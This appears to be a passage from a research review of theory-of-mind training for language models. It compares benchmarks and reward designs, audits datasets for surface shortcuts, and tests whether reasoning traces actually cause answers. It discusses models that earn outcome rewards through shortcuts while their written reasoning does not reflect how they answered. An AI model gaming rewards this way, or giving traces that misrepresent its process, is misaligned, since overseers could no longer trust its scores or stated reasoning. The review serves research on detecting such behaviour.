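The traces with almost no consistent logic received the highest faithfulness score. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model using a shortcut writes only a few words and doesn't need to make anything up. A trace can't misreport the story if it makes no claims about it. In most research on reasoning traces, however, "faithful" means that the trace reflects the process that produced the answer, which a judge cannot measure from the text alone.

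Brevity may also explain part of the fall in consistency from 4.5 to 1.0, although this fall looks more serious. Zhong and colleagues define consistency partly as the absence of contradictions, and a trace of a few words has little room for contradictions, so the raters presumably marked it down for containing no argument. The score is good evidence that training on ExploreToM destroyed the visible reasoning, but it provides little evidence of what the model was doing instead.

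This result is also hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models keep their reasoning, since Zhong and colleagues' standard model has seven billion parameters. The training differed in several ways. Lu and colleagues mixed in Hi-ToM stories and used a learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, that was 40 times lower. Model size may matter, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

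The two groups may also be reading similar traces differently. Zhong and colleagues criticise a Hi-ToM trace because the model works out what Jack believes about some beans and then jumps straight to what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack believes. In the tomato story, Lu and colleagues' best model similarly worked out what Ella believed when she left and then put the other three names in front of that belief, though it also noted which moves other characters had missed. Both traces fit the earliest-leaver rule about as well as they fit belief tracking.

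### Giving the trace to another model

Both groups tested whether traces contain useful information by giving them to a model that had not received the training. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the story, the fourth-order question and a trace, then repeated the test without the trace's concluding sentence.

| Trace given to GPT-4o-mini | Whole trace | Conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | |
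| From the trained 3-billion-parameter model | 76.17% | 55.83% |
| From the trained 7-billion-parameter long-text model | 91.83% | 77.33% |

Zhong and colleagues took reasoning traces from models trained on the unflagged datasets, removed the final answers, and gave the traces to the original untrained model. Its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent on OpenToM and from 67.5 to 82.0 per cent on ToMATO. On each dataset, this was about two thirds of the gain from training.

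So the traces contain helpful information, but that information may just be the answer. Removing the last sentence from the long-text model's trace about the tomato still leaves three earlier sentences in which Ella believes the tomato is in the red envelope. The three-billion-parameter model's shorter trace makes the answer even more obvious, because the red envelope is the only container it mentions. GPT-4o-mini could get both right by picking the container that the trace associates with Ella.

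A helpful trace doesn't necessarily show belief tracking, even without a leak. Suppose a trace had only one line, stating where the tomato was when the first character left. A second model that repeated that location would do well on fourth-order questions, but the information would come from the first-exit rule.

A stricter test would replace every container name in the trace with a blank, leaving statements like "Ella left before Mila's move". If the second model still improved, the trace would be supplying facts about who saw what. Researchers could also give the second model a trace written for one question and ask it a different question about the same story. A trace that records everyone's beliefs should help with questions about Benjamin as well as Ella, while one that only leaks the answer should help only with the original question.

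Zhong and colleagues' error analysis bears more directly on whether the written reasoning causes the answer. Three PhD students sorted the trained model's mistakes and found that in about 15 per cent of them, the reasoning was logically correct but the model chose the wrong option. In those cases, the answer clearly didn't follow from the reasoning. But the model was 89.1 per cent accurate on OpenToM, so such cases would make up less than 2 per cent of all its answers.

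Right answers with faulty reasoning matter more for detecting shortcuts, and an analysis of errors can't find them. In a ToMi example from Lu and colleagues, Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle after Ava has left. Their three-billion-parameter model wrote that the story mentions no relocation of the pumpkin, and concluded that Emily expects Ava to look in the basket. The answer is right, but nothing in the trace separates what Ava knows from what Emily knows. Counting how often right answers come with traces like this would be more useful than another average rating.

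### Attention to the decisive sentences

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, writes each new word using attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Zhong and colleagues used these weights to check whether their trained model drew on the right parts of the story.

They took 50 examples each from OpenToM and ToMATO, and three PhD students marked the smallest set of sentences that settles each answer. The researchers then ranked the sentences by the average attention they received in the network's last layer while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. In 89 of the 100 cases, all the marked sentences were among the top three. (Where there were more than three marked sentences, three had to be captured.)

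The 89 per cent is far above chance. In a story of 15 sentences with two marked ones, a random top three would include both only about 3 per cent of the time. But the paper gives no such count for the untrained or fine-tuned models. It only includes pictures of individual examples, in which those models' attention is more scattered. Without the counts, we can't tell how much of the 89 per cent came from training.

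Attention to a sentence also doesn't establish that the sentence affected the answer. By the last layer, every position already contains information from many sentences, and the network can attend to a position without this changing its output.

Even if the decisive sentences affected the answer, a shortcut could use the same sentences. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Sophie sees an onion in a box and leaves, and Frank then moves it. The model attended strongly to the sentences about Sophie leaving and Frank moving the onion. A model that tracks Sophie's belief needs those sentences, but so does one that simply reports where the onion was when she left.

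### Commitment before the reasoning

Another approach measures when a model settles on its answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning after each step, made the model start its answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a few continuations. Responses that depended on a hint or a flaw in the reward tended to show high confidence early. A detector based on this pattern did better in every setting than GPT-4o reading the traces.

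Zhang and colleagues tested this general method on mathematics and computer code, using models with three or four billion parameters, but not on theory-of-mind tasks. Early confidence would be ambiguous on belief stories, because a model that had tracked every character's beliefs while reading could also have high confidence in its answer before writing anything.

### Changing a belief in the trace

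Changing a trace directly tests whether it causes the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as propagated.

With a nine-billion-parameter Google Gemma model, errors propagated in 3.9 per cent of continuations on school-level maths problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, respectively. Jia and Mu conclude that the trace matters more when the task is hard for the model.

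None of these was a theory-of-mind dataset. If the pattern holds for belief stories, training that makes the stories easy should also reduce the traces' influence on the answers, even when the traces stay long and coherent. In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the influence of the reasoning often fell as accuracy rose, which is consistent with this prediction.

The same kind of test would work with the four-box story, where Ben last saw the ball in box 3. Suppose the model's trace lists where Carl, Ann and Ben each think the ball is, in that order. An experimenter changes Ben's entry to box 1, stops the trace there, and asks for the answer about Ben. A second version also moves Ben's entry to the front of the list, so Ann's comes last.

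| Trace | Model uses Ben's entry | Model repeats the last box | Model ignores the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben's entry changed to box 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with Ben's entry first | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second version is necessary because a model could match the altered belief just by copying the nearest box number. As a further control, changing Ann's entry should not change the answer about Ben. If it does, the model may be reacting to any change in the text.

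If the model answers box 3 when given the altered traces, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have answered without using the trace, or it may have detected that Ben's entry contradicts the story and corrected it, as a good belief tracker should. Jia and Mu also had trouble making this distinction. The share of recovered answers that their rating model classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given.

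An experimenter can leave the trace as it is and prevent the model from attending to it while writing the answer. If the answers stay just as accurate, the model didn't need to attend to the trace at that point. Blocking attention to the story instead tests whether the model can answer from the trace alone.

Some systems store beliefs as numbers, which makes belief tracking easier to check. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), the part of the model that predicts a person's action takes explicit belief values as input. Reversing values close to 0 or 1 while holding the observations fixed changed the predicted actions considerably, but reversing values near 0.5 had very little effect. Confident beliefs therefore helped determine the predictions.

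HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, goes further by making the answer depend entirely on what the model writes. A language model reads the story once and records who had access to each event and who knew about that access. An ordinary program then works out the answer from those records alone. On 500 questions designed to resist simpler strategies, HopTrace averaged 76.6 per cent accuracy across four models, compared with 55.2 per cent when the same models reasoned step by step in prose.

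HopTrace's program uses only the records to produce its answer, so the records are certain to have caused it. But the language model that wrote the records may have made mistakes. If it left out that Ben was watching through the window, the program will work out the wrong belief even though each of its steps is correct.

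## Training on data with the shortcuts removed

If neither a model's score nor its written reasoning reliably shows what it has learned, it may be safer to train it on stories that can only be solved by tracking beliefs. One argument for improving the stories rather than the reward is that outcome rewards already work in mathematics, and would favour belief tracking too if conflict items were common enough.

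### Ways to clean a dataset

Balancing the answers removes the simplest shortcuts. If the answer to 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions is yes, a model can score 80 per cent by always saying yes. Discarding questions answered yes until half of the answers are no reduces this to 50 per cent. The answers also have to be balanced within each kind of question, because if every first-order answer is yes and every second-order answer is no, a model can score 100 per cent without using the stories. Discarding items can also create a new clue, as it did in ToMi, where balancing the story types made Anne's exit a sign that Sally knows where the object is.

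Rules such as "the character is mistaken" give the right answer in every false-belief story but fail on true-belief controls. For any other rule they know about, developers can raise the share of conflict items, where the rule gives the wrong answer. Stories assembled at random contain few conflict items. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories with two to four people and two to four object moves, and found that only 5 to 9 per cent of the questions had an answer that differed from the real state of the world. A rule that ignores beliefs and reports the real state would answer the rest correctly.

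About 70 in every 1,000 of these questions are conflict items for this rule. Raising that share to the 40 per cent needed for a model whose tracking is 60 per cent accurate would mean keeping only 105 of the other 930. Raising it much further would reward the opposite shortcut, ruling out the object's real location.

Pairing each story with a minimally edited version that changes the correct answer gives a stronger guarantee. A rule that ignores the edited detail gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets at most 50 per cent right, even if nobody anticipated the rule. But a rule that depends on the edited words, like the "looks inside" rule, can still get both right, so the same change needs to be worded in different ways.

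Minimal edits can also make a story incoherent. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a BigToM story in which somebody opens a gate and causes a flood. If the edited version keeps the gate closed, the later flood makes no sense. The researchers wrote simpler stories for their own experiments partly for this reason.

Zhong and colleagues chose their datasets by filtering them through an audit. This method is weaker than pairing because it doesn't protect against shortcuts that nobody has found.

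OpenToM's attitude questions ask how one character would feel about another's action. A considerate character would normally do something welcome, so a model could guess the answer from personality alone. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues randomly flipped what the character who moves the object believes about the other's preferences. For example, Amy may be considerate but wrongly think that Sam hates his rubber duck, so she takes it away and upsets him. The researchers also revised 17.8 per cent of the draft narratives to remove phrases that gave away an answer or overlapped too much with a question.

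The flipped preferences exposed a shortcut in existing models. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4-Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one only when the character who had moved the object had an inconsiderate or negativistic personality. The model seems to have judged the action by the character's personality.

### Searching for stories that models get wrong

ExploreToM takes a different approach, which is to look for difficult stories. A language model first proposes a setting with characters, rooms, an object and plausible containers. The program then adds a few actions at a time, using a method called A* search to decide which partial story to extend. It picks the partial story s with the lowest value of

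f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the chosen model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The other term, h(s), is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to end up with the features the user asked for, such as a certain number of people:

h(s) = α × (1 − share of sampled continuations with those features)

Sclar and colleagues set α to 0.1 and sampled 50 continuations. Suppose the model gets 40 per cent of the questions on one partial story right, and 30 of the 50 continuations have the right features. Then f is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The program would extend this story before an easier one with f = 0.50.

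GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9 per cent on some kinds of story, and Llama-3.1 70B's was as low as zero. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the kinds of event in the stories rather than from the search. When the researchers used the same budget to generate stories at random and kept the hardest, those stories were only two percentage points easier.

The fine-tuning results are the best evidence that models can also learn from ExploreToM's stories. The fine-tuned Llama model gained 27 points on ToMi and 29 on Hi-ToM, and it kept high accuracy on ExploreToM stories with more people and more actions than its training stories. Its score fell only from 69 to 67 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and stayed at 96 per cent on a test of following the state of a dialogue. Its training stories left out secret watching, one of the situations that separate belief tracking from simpler rules,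 so these results don't show whether it learned to handle that situation.

### Why a hard dataset can still have a shortcut

The audit later flagged ExploreToM, even though the dataset was designed to defeat language models, because the search lowers the accuracy of the chosen model, not of surface rules. One of Sclar and colleagues' examples shows the difference. David and Sarah are in a study, and Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet. David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest while Sarah is still there.

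| Where will they search? | Correct answer | GPT-4o | Last-container rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | cabinet | cabinet | chest |
| Sarah | chest | cabinet | chest |
| Mark | chest | chest | chest |

GPT-4o's mistake about Sarah lowers its accuracy, which makes the search more likely to choose the story, but the last-container rule answers that question correctly. If a rule and a model make unrelated mistakes, selecting stories that the model gets wrong leaves the rule as accurate as before. The model's failures will be conflict items, and the search will collect them, only if the model already follows the rule.

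Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about, and roughly half of the questions on their adversarial stories meet this definition. The question about Sarah is interesting because the answer for David is different, but it is not a conflict item for the last-container rule. GPT-4o scored 58 per cent on interesting questions and 37 per cent on the rest. Many of the stories were therefore hard because the model failed to track events, not because it mixed up different characters' beliefs.

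### Training on four unflagged datasets

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the four datasets their audit did not flag. On OpenToM, they compared fine-tuning on answers with two kinds of reinforcement learning that used only the outcome reward. They separately tried adding a reward for identifying characters' roles. The table gives the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Coarse location questions ask whether a character thinks the object is still in its original location, and fine ones ask exactly where they think it is.

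| OpenToM questions | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answer only | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first order | 49 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Coarse location, second order | 51 | 85 | 84 | 91 |
| Fine location, first order | 48 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Fine location, second order | 33 | 68 | 71 | 85 |
| Effects of the move, first order | 55 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
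| Effects of the move, second order | 53 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Attitude | 36 | 65 | 36 | 76 |
| **Average** | **46.4** | **83.1** | **78.7** | **89.1** |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat fine-tuning by six points on average. None of this lead came from first-order questions; about three quarters came from second-order questions and the rest from attitude questions. Written reasoning ought to help with these questions, since they take more steps.

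The answer-only version scored lower than fine-tuning mainly because its accuracy on attitude questions stayed at 36 per cent. On the other six kinds of question, it averaged 85.8 per cent and fine-tuning averaged 86.2. A model that answers in a word or two may give the same answer in every attempt, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. That could explain the lack of improvement on attitude, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test it.

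Reinforcement learning with reasoning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on ToMATO's conversations, where it reached 90.0 per cent and fine-tuning reached 87.9. The score before training was 67.5 per cent. On the two datasets with video, reinforcement learning with reasoning averaged 82.2 per cent and fine-tuning averaged 74.8.

These scores may overstate how well the models handle new stories. Zhong and colleagues describe sampling about 2,800 OpenToM questions for training and others for testing, but don't mention keeping the stories separate. OpenToM has only 696 stories. If the training questions were drawn at random from all of them, about 98 per cent of the stories would have supplied at least one. The models would then have trained on other questions about nearly all the test stories. This should help both training methods, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the gap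 between them.

### From first-order to second-order questions

In a harder test, Zhong and colleagues trained models only on OpenToM's first-order questions and tested them on second-order ones. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised accuracy from 45.7 to 74.3 per cent, while fine-tuning raised it to 65.3 per cent. The two methods differed most on fine location questions, where reinforcement learning reached 59 per cent and fine-tuning 44 per cent. In the same experiment on ToMATO, reinforcement learning reached 84.8 per cent and fine-tuning 81.7 per cent, and questions about knowledge accounted for about three quarters of the difference.

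This is good evidence that the two methods taught different things, but not necessarily that either taught models to reason about nested beliefs. In a typical OpenToM story, Amy moves an object and Sam either sees her do it or doesn't. If he saw, he thinks she knows the new place. If he didn't, he thinks the object is still in the old place and that she thinks so too. Either way, Sam thinks Amy believes what he believes. A model can therefore answer "From Sam's perspective, does Amy think the duck is in its initial location?" by working out only where Sam thinks the duck is, which is a first-order question.

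Both second-order location questions that Zhong and colleagues give as examples are of this kind. Questions about what Amy thinks Sam believes are more demanding, because Sam may have watched secretly or missed the move. Xu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did worse on second-order location questions about the mover's view. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would show how much of the 74.3 per cent required reasoning about nested beliefs.

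### Transfer to other datasets

Zhong and colleagues also tested their seven-billion-parameter OpenToM models on two other datasets.

| Tested on | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised accuracy on both held-out datasets, whereas the same training on ExploreToM had lowered it on Hi-ToM. This is consistent with the argument for better data, but the two experiments also used different held-out datasets. A fairer comparison would test both models on ToMATO.

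The rise on ExploreToM is also hard to interpret, because surface rules can score 87 per cent or more on that dataset. A model could gain nine points by more reliably naming the only room in the story. That leaves a 2.9-point gain on ToMATO as the only improvement on a different, unflagged dataset.

The loss on ToMATO after fine-tuning suggests that clean data is not enough by itself, unless differences in answer format caused it.

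### Rewriting the stories to flip the answer

Zhong and colleagues used the paired-edit method to test for shortcuts that the audit had missed. GPT-5 changed a decisive detail in each story, for example "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed. They report accuracy on the original and rewritten stories, and a lower bound on flip consistency, the share of correctly answered originals whose rewritten versions the tested model also gets right.

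Let A be accuracy on the originals and B accuracy on the rewritten stories. The model fails on a share 1 − A of the originals and 1 − B of the rewrites. Even if these failures never fall on the same pair, they spoil at most (1 − A) + (1 − B) of the pairs, so the model gets both versions right in at least A + B − 1 of them. Dividing by A gives the bound:

flip consistency ≥ (A + B − 1) / A

For the fine-tuned model on OpenToM, the lower bound is (0.8314 + 0.6600 − 1) / 0.8314 = 0.591. After reinforcement learning, it is (0.8914 + 0.8124 − 1) / 0.8914 = 0.790. Flip consistency also has an upper bound, which Zhong and colleagues don't report. The model can't get both versions right more often than it gets the rewritten one right, so this bound is B / A, or 1 if that is smaller.

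| Dataset and training | Original | Rewritten | Flip consistency, lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, untrained | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenToM, fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 79.4% |
| OpenToM, reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 91.1% |
| ToMATO, untrained | 69.0% | 68.0% | 53.6% | 98.6% |
| ToMATO, fine-tuning | 87.9% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 83.9% |
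| ToMATO, reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 94.8% |

On both datasets, the two trained models' ranges overlap by less than half a point, so reinforcement learning with reasoning almost certainly produced the more consistent model. The bounds are calculated from only the two accuracies; counting the pairs directly would have given exact figures.

The fine-tuned model also responded to the edits. If it had given the same answer to both versions in every pair, its accuracies on the two versions would add up to no more than 100 per cent. They add up to 149, so it must have changed its answer correctly in at least 49 per cent of the pairs. Its fall of 17.1 points could come from surface cues or from memorised stories, since a remembered answer is wrong after the rewrite.

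After reinforcement learning, accuracy still fell by 7.9 points on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues inspected the remaining errors and attribute most of them to rewrites that left the correct answer ambiguous. They report that removing those pairs reduces the fall, but do not say by how much.

If some rewrites have unusable answers that no model gets right, the untrained model's drop from 69 to 68 per cent on ToMATO gives a rough estimate of their share, about 1.4 per cent. That share would lower the reinforcement-learning model's score by about 1.3 points, but the score fell by 4.7. Unless the rewrites also made some questions easier for the untrained model, most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps a remaining shortcut or memorised stories.

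A model could still pass this test by learning the usual phrases for whether the second character saw the move, because OpenToM's stories always mention it. Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5 move OpenToM's household stories to hospitals, museums and airports while keeping the plots. On the rewritten stories, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 7.2 points for the fine-tuned model, so the first depended less on familiar settings. These rewrites would not reveal whether a model had learned a shortcut based on the plot.

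### What the fine-tuned models didn't learn from

Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage in all of these comparisons because its training examples contained only answers, while the best reinforcement-learning model wrote out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that both methods then need only correct answers, and worked reasoning is expensive to collect. That makes the comparison fair in cost, but because the study didn't fine-tune a model on worked reasoning, it can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of writing out reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning had no general advantage over fine-tuning.

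The results also cover only questions up to second order. Zhong and colleagues found no unflagged dataset with deeper nesting, so they couldn't test whether clean data would help with the third- and fourth-order questions that had first made them suspicious of Hi-ToM.

### An independent comparison

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, by Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), comes closest to an independent check. They trained five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models on four datasets, including OpenToM's coarse location questions. They used answer-only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with free reasoning, and a version of each method with a single "if … then" sentence before the answer. GPT-5-mini wrote the sentences used for fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on the answer and the format. The table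 gives accuracy in per cent on 416 OpenToM questions.

| Model | Fine-tuning, answer only | Fine-tuning, rule first | Reinforcement learning, free reasoning | Reinforcement learning, rule first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 billion | 65.6 | 55.3 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 billion | 69.0 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3 billion | 81.5 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 7 billion | 82.5 | 77.4 | 85.9 | 90.5 |
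| Qwen 14 billion | 92.1 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Llama 1 billion | 64.2 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 billion | 74.8 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 8 billion | 83.9 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 93.0 |

Reinforcement learning with free reasoning beat answer-only fine-tuning in two of the eight models, those with seven and eight billion parameters. The result for the seven-billion-parameter model matches Zhong and colleagues' main result. But they also found an advantage at three billion parameters, where Oh and colleagues found a small disadvantage. The benefit of free reasoning on this dataset therefore seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

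The rule-first columns partly test whether fine-tuning does worse only because it lacks written reasoning. This is probably not the whole reason. Fine-tuning on a written rule made seven of the eight models less accurate than fine-tuning on the answer alone, while reinforcement learning with a rule gave the best score in every model with at least three billion parameters. However, the rule is only one sentence, much less than a worked solution, and the reinforcement-learning models first had a short round of fine-tuning on rules. Without that round, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 per cent in one run, only a point above free reasoning.

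The same experiments can be used to test Zhong and colleagues' claim that shortcuts reverse the ranking of training methods. If the claim is right, answer-only fine-tuning should do better on Hi-ToM, and reinforcement learning with free reasoning should do better on OpenToM. On Hi-ToM, reinforcement learning was ahead in six of the eight models, level in one and behind in one, roughly the opposite of its record on OpenToM. However, no model trained by either method reached 60 per cent on Hi-ToM, so none was fully using a shortcut that reportedly scores 95 per cent. The test also had only 180 questions, too few to measure small differences reliably.

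Oh and colleagues did not flip the answers in any stories or train on one dataset and test on another. Only Zhong and colleagues' own experiments support their results on rewritten stories and on transfer, which matter most for distinguishing belief tracking from a shortcut.

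## Rewarding the intermediate steps as well as the answer

Cleaning a dataset can leave shortcuts that nobody has found. If only answers are rewarded, a model that uses one of these shortcuts gets the same reward as a model that tracks beliefs whenever both give the same answer. The alternative is to also reward the model for the beliefs it infers on the way to the answer.

### What a belief reward would check

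Nina and Omar are in a kitchen, and a key is in the drawer. Omar leaves. Nina moves the key to a jar. Omar comes back and looks in the jar. Where does Omar think the key is?

The last-container rule produces the correct answer, the jar, so it earns the full outcome reward. The model could also be required to write down both characters' beliefs after every event, and a program could compare each entry with a belief tracker's record.

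| After this event | Nina's belief | Omar's belief | Last-container rule, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Omar leaves | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Nina moves the key | jar | drawer | jar (wrong for Omar) |
| Omar looks in the jar | jar | jar | jar |

The rule fails after the third event, when Omar is out of the room and still believes the key is in the drawer. It gets no belief reward if the reward requires a perfect record, but seven eighths of the reward if each correct entry earns credit, because the two characters agree most of the time.

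A developer could run the same check with an ordinary outcome reward by ending the story after the third event and asking the same question. The shortened story is a conflict item for the rule. A belief reward works like asking the question after every event, so it can penalise a rule even when the rule gets the story's final question right. It also gives GRPO a training signal when all eight answers are wrong but some of the records are better than others.

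Whether tracking then earns more than the rule depends on the numbers. In the earlier illustration, the rule answered 95 per cent of questions correctly and tracking succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Add a second point for a perfect record, and assume that an attempt at tracking gets both the record and the answer right or gets neither. Tracking earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average. The rule earns 0.95 for its answers, plus the share of stories in which its record is perfect. That share must be below 0.25 for tracking to earn more, so the rule has to slip up somewhere in at least three quarters of the stories. Making the record worth two points lowers this to 57.5 per cent. (GRPO's scaling would shift these figures somewhat.)

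The published designs reward something less complete than this record.

### Naming whose belief is about whom

About half of the genuine mistakes that Zhong and colleagues found in their trained model came from confusing characters or objects, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. They therefore added a reward for getting the roles right. At each order k, the model names the character whose mind the question is about, aₖ, and what that mental state concerns, tₖ. In "Does Sam think Amy believes the duck is in the basket?", the pairs would presumably be Sam and Amy, then Amy and the duck. The extra reward is

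R_role = 1 if aₖ and tₖ are both correct at every order k, and 0 otherwise

The role reward comes on top of one point for the format and one for the answer. With it, accuracy rose slightly, from 89.14 to 90.56 per cent on OpenToM and from 90.00 to 91.92 per cent on ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues got 90.84 and 91.12 per cent without the role reward, just by replacing GRPO with a variant called DAPO.

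The bigger problem is that the question contains all the roles. A model can name them correctly without reading the story, answer with the last container, and earn all three points whenever that container is right. The reward usefully corrects a mistake in reading questions, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts. It might even help a model apply the earliest-leaver rule, which requires knowing which characters are in the chain. Zhong and colleagues tried the role reward only on datasets that had passed their audit, and they report no results for it on stories with reversed answers.

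### Writing an if-then rule before answering

Oh and colleagues had models write an "if … then" sentence before answering, connecting what a character perceives with what that character believes or does. Across five Qwen models and four datasets, accuracy averaged 74.2 per cent with the sentence and 67.0 per cent with free reasoning. Averages calculated from their results show that the gain varied a lot between datasets.

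| Dataset | Free reasoning | Rule first | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 35.3% | 47.0% | 11.7 |
| ToMi | 71.4% | 82.6% | 11.2 |
| BigToM | 87.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| OpenToM | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.3 |

The two large gains are on datasets that Zhong and colleagues flagged for shortcuts, and the smallest is on one they didn't flag. An if-then sentence is as convenient for stating a surface rule as for working out who missed a move, so these scores could reflect either one.

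The reward doesn't help decide between them, because it doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. It is still an outcome reward. A response gains or loses 2 points for the answer and 0.5 for the format, which requires little more than the word "if" followed by some text.

Oh and colleagues give examples of models that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which such a reward can fail to penalize. In a BigToM story, Tanya checks her app's code and finds it free of errors, and then a coworker brings in donuts. The smallest model wrote that if Tanya notices the donuts, she believes the code is free of errors. In a Hi-ToM story, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rule that depended on Benjamin never having entered the cellar, although the story's first sentence puts him there.

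Most of the gain may come from the short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Without that round, which used at most 100 examples per dataset, writing a rule beat free reasoning by only 0.84 points on average. Including it added another 5.95 points. The models that reasoned freely did not get this fine-tuning. Brevity is a less likely explanation on Hi-ToM, where telling the free-reasoning models to keep their traces to about one sentence improved their average by less than two points.

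### Scoring the whole trace

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, do reward the content of the reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on 700 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and other mental states. A researcher and a psychology student wrote the questions to be hard to answer from surface cues. The reward is

R = F × [2A + τ(w₁S + w₂C)] × L

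F is the reward for following the format, and A is the reward for a correct answer. S is GPT-4o's rating of whether the trace goes through four stages in order: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out goals and choosing a response. C is another trained model's score for whether the content of those stages is right. L shrinks towards zero if the trace is too short, too long or repetitive. The constant τ scales the two reasoning rewards, and their weights w₁ and w₂ grow during training, so the answer counts most at the start.

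Wu and colleagues also trained models with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over eight tests and the percentage accuracy on Hi-ToM, which they did not use for training.

| Reward | 4 billion: average | 4 billion: Hi-ToM | 8 billion: average | 8 billion: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Answer and format only | 63.3 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
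| All except length | 67.5 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
| All except the order of stages | 66.6 | 56.2 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| All except content | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Full reward | 68.8 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 70.8 |

This is the most informative comparison of the four designs because a model was trained on the same questions with and without the step rewards. The full reward led to higher scores at both model sizes. But in the larger model, rewarding answers alone produced 11.3 of the 13.9 points gained. About 85 per cent of the full reward's remaining advantage came from two of the eight tests, Hi-ToM and a set of 100 questions from the same collection as the training data.

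The Hi-ToM results also make it hard to credit the reasoning rewards in particular. In the eight-billion-parameter model, removing only the length reward eliminated nearly all of the advantage, while removing either reasoning reward lowered the score by 1.3 points or less. In the four-billion-parameter model from the same family, the reasoning rewards mattered much more than the length reward. The full reward helps with nested beliefs, but which part of it helps seems to differ between the two models.

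Wu and colleagues also counted how often each model referred to the answer options. The model trained on answers alone often did so more than five times in the opening stage of its trace, when it should have been noticing cues in the story. The model trained with the full reward rarely mentioned the options until the end, and then only about 1.3 times. The researchers conclude that answer-only training leaves a model starting from the options and justifying one, instead of reasoning its way to an answer.

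The count fits that description, but the untrained model showed the same pattern, so answer-only training probably didn't cause it, though it failed to remove it. The reward for the order of stages also discourages early references to the options. A low count therefore shows that the model changed what it wrote, but the model could still have been comparing options without naming them. A stronger test would withhold the options until the model had finished its trace.

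The evidence from reading the traces is thin too. Human judges checked 80 cases and found correct interpretations in 77.5 per cent with the full reward and 71.3 per cent without the content reward, a difference of five traces.

### Rewarding the belief behind a request

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests for help instead of stories. For example, a user gets an error saying that a Python package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Reinstalling it won't fix the error, so a good assistant has to work out what the user wrongly believes.

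They trained Qwen3-8B to state the user's belief and background before offering a solution, with this reward:

r = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × background + 0.4 × solution

A perfect solution with the wrong belief and background thus earns half the maximum. The training data were 6,522 generated conversations about software, teaching and personal preferences. The table gives scores out of 100 when the model could read ten turns of conversation.

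| Subject | Belief, before → after | Solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 31.9 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 58.3 |
| Culture | 40.9 → 52.4 | 24.8 → 33.8 |
| Software | 41.3 → 49.4 | 25.7 → 33.7 |
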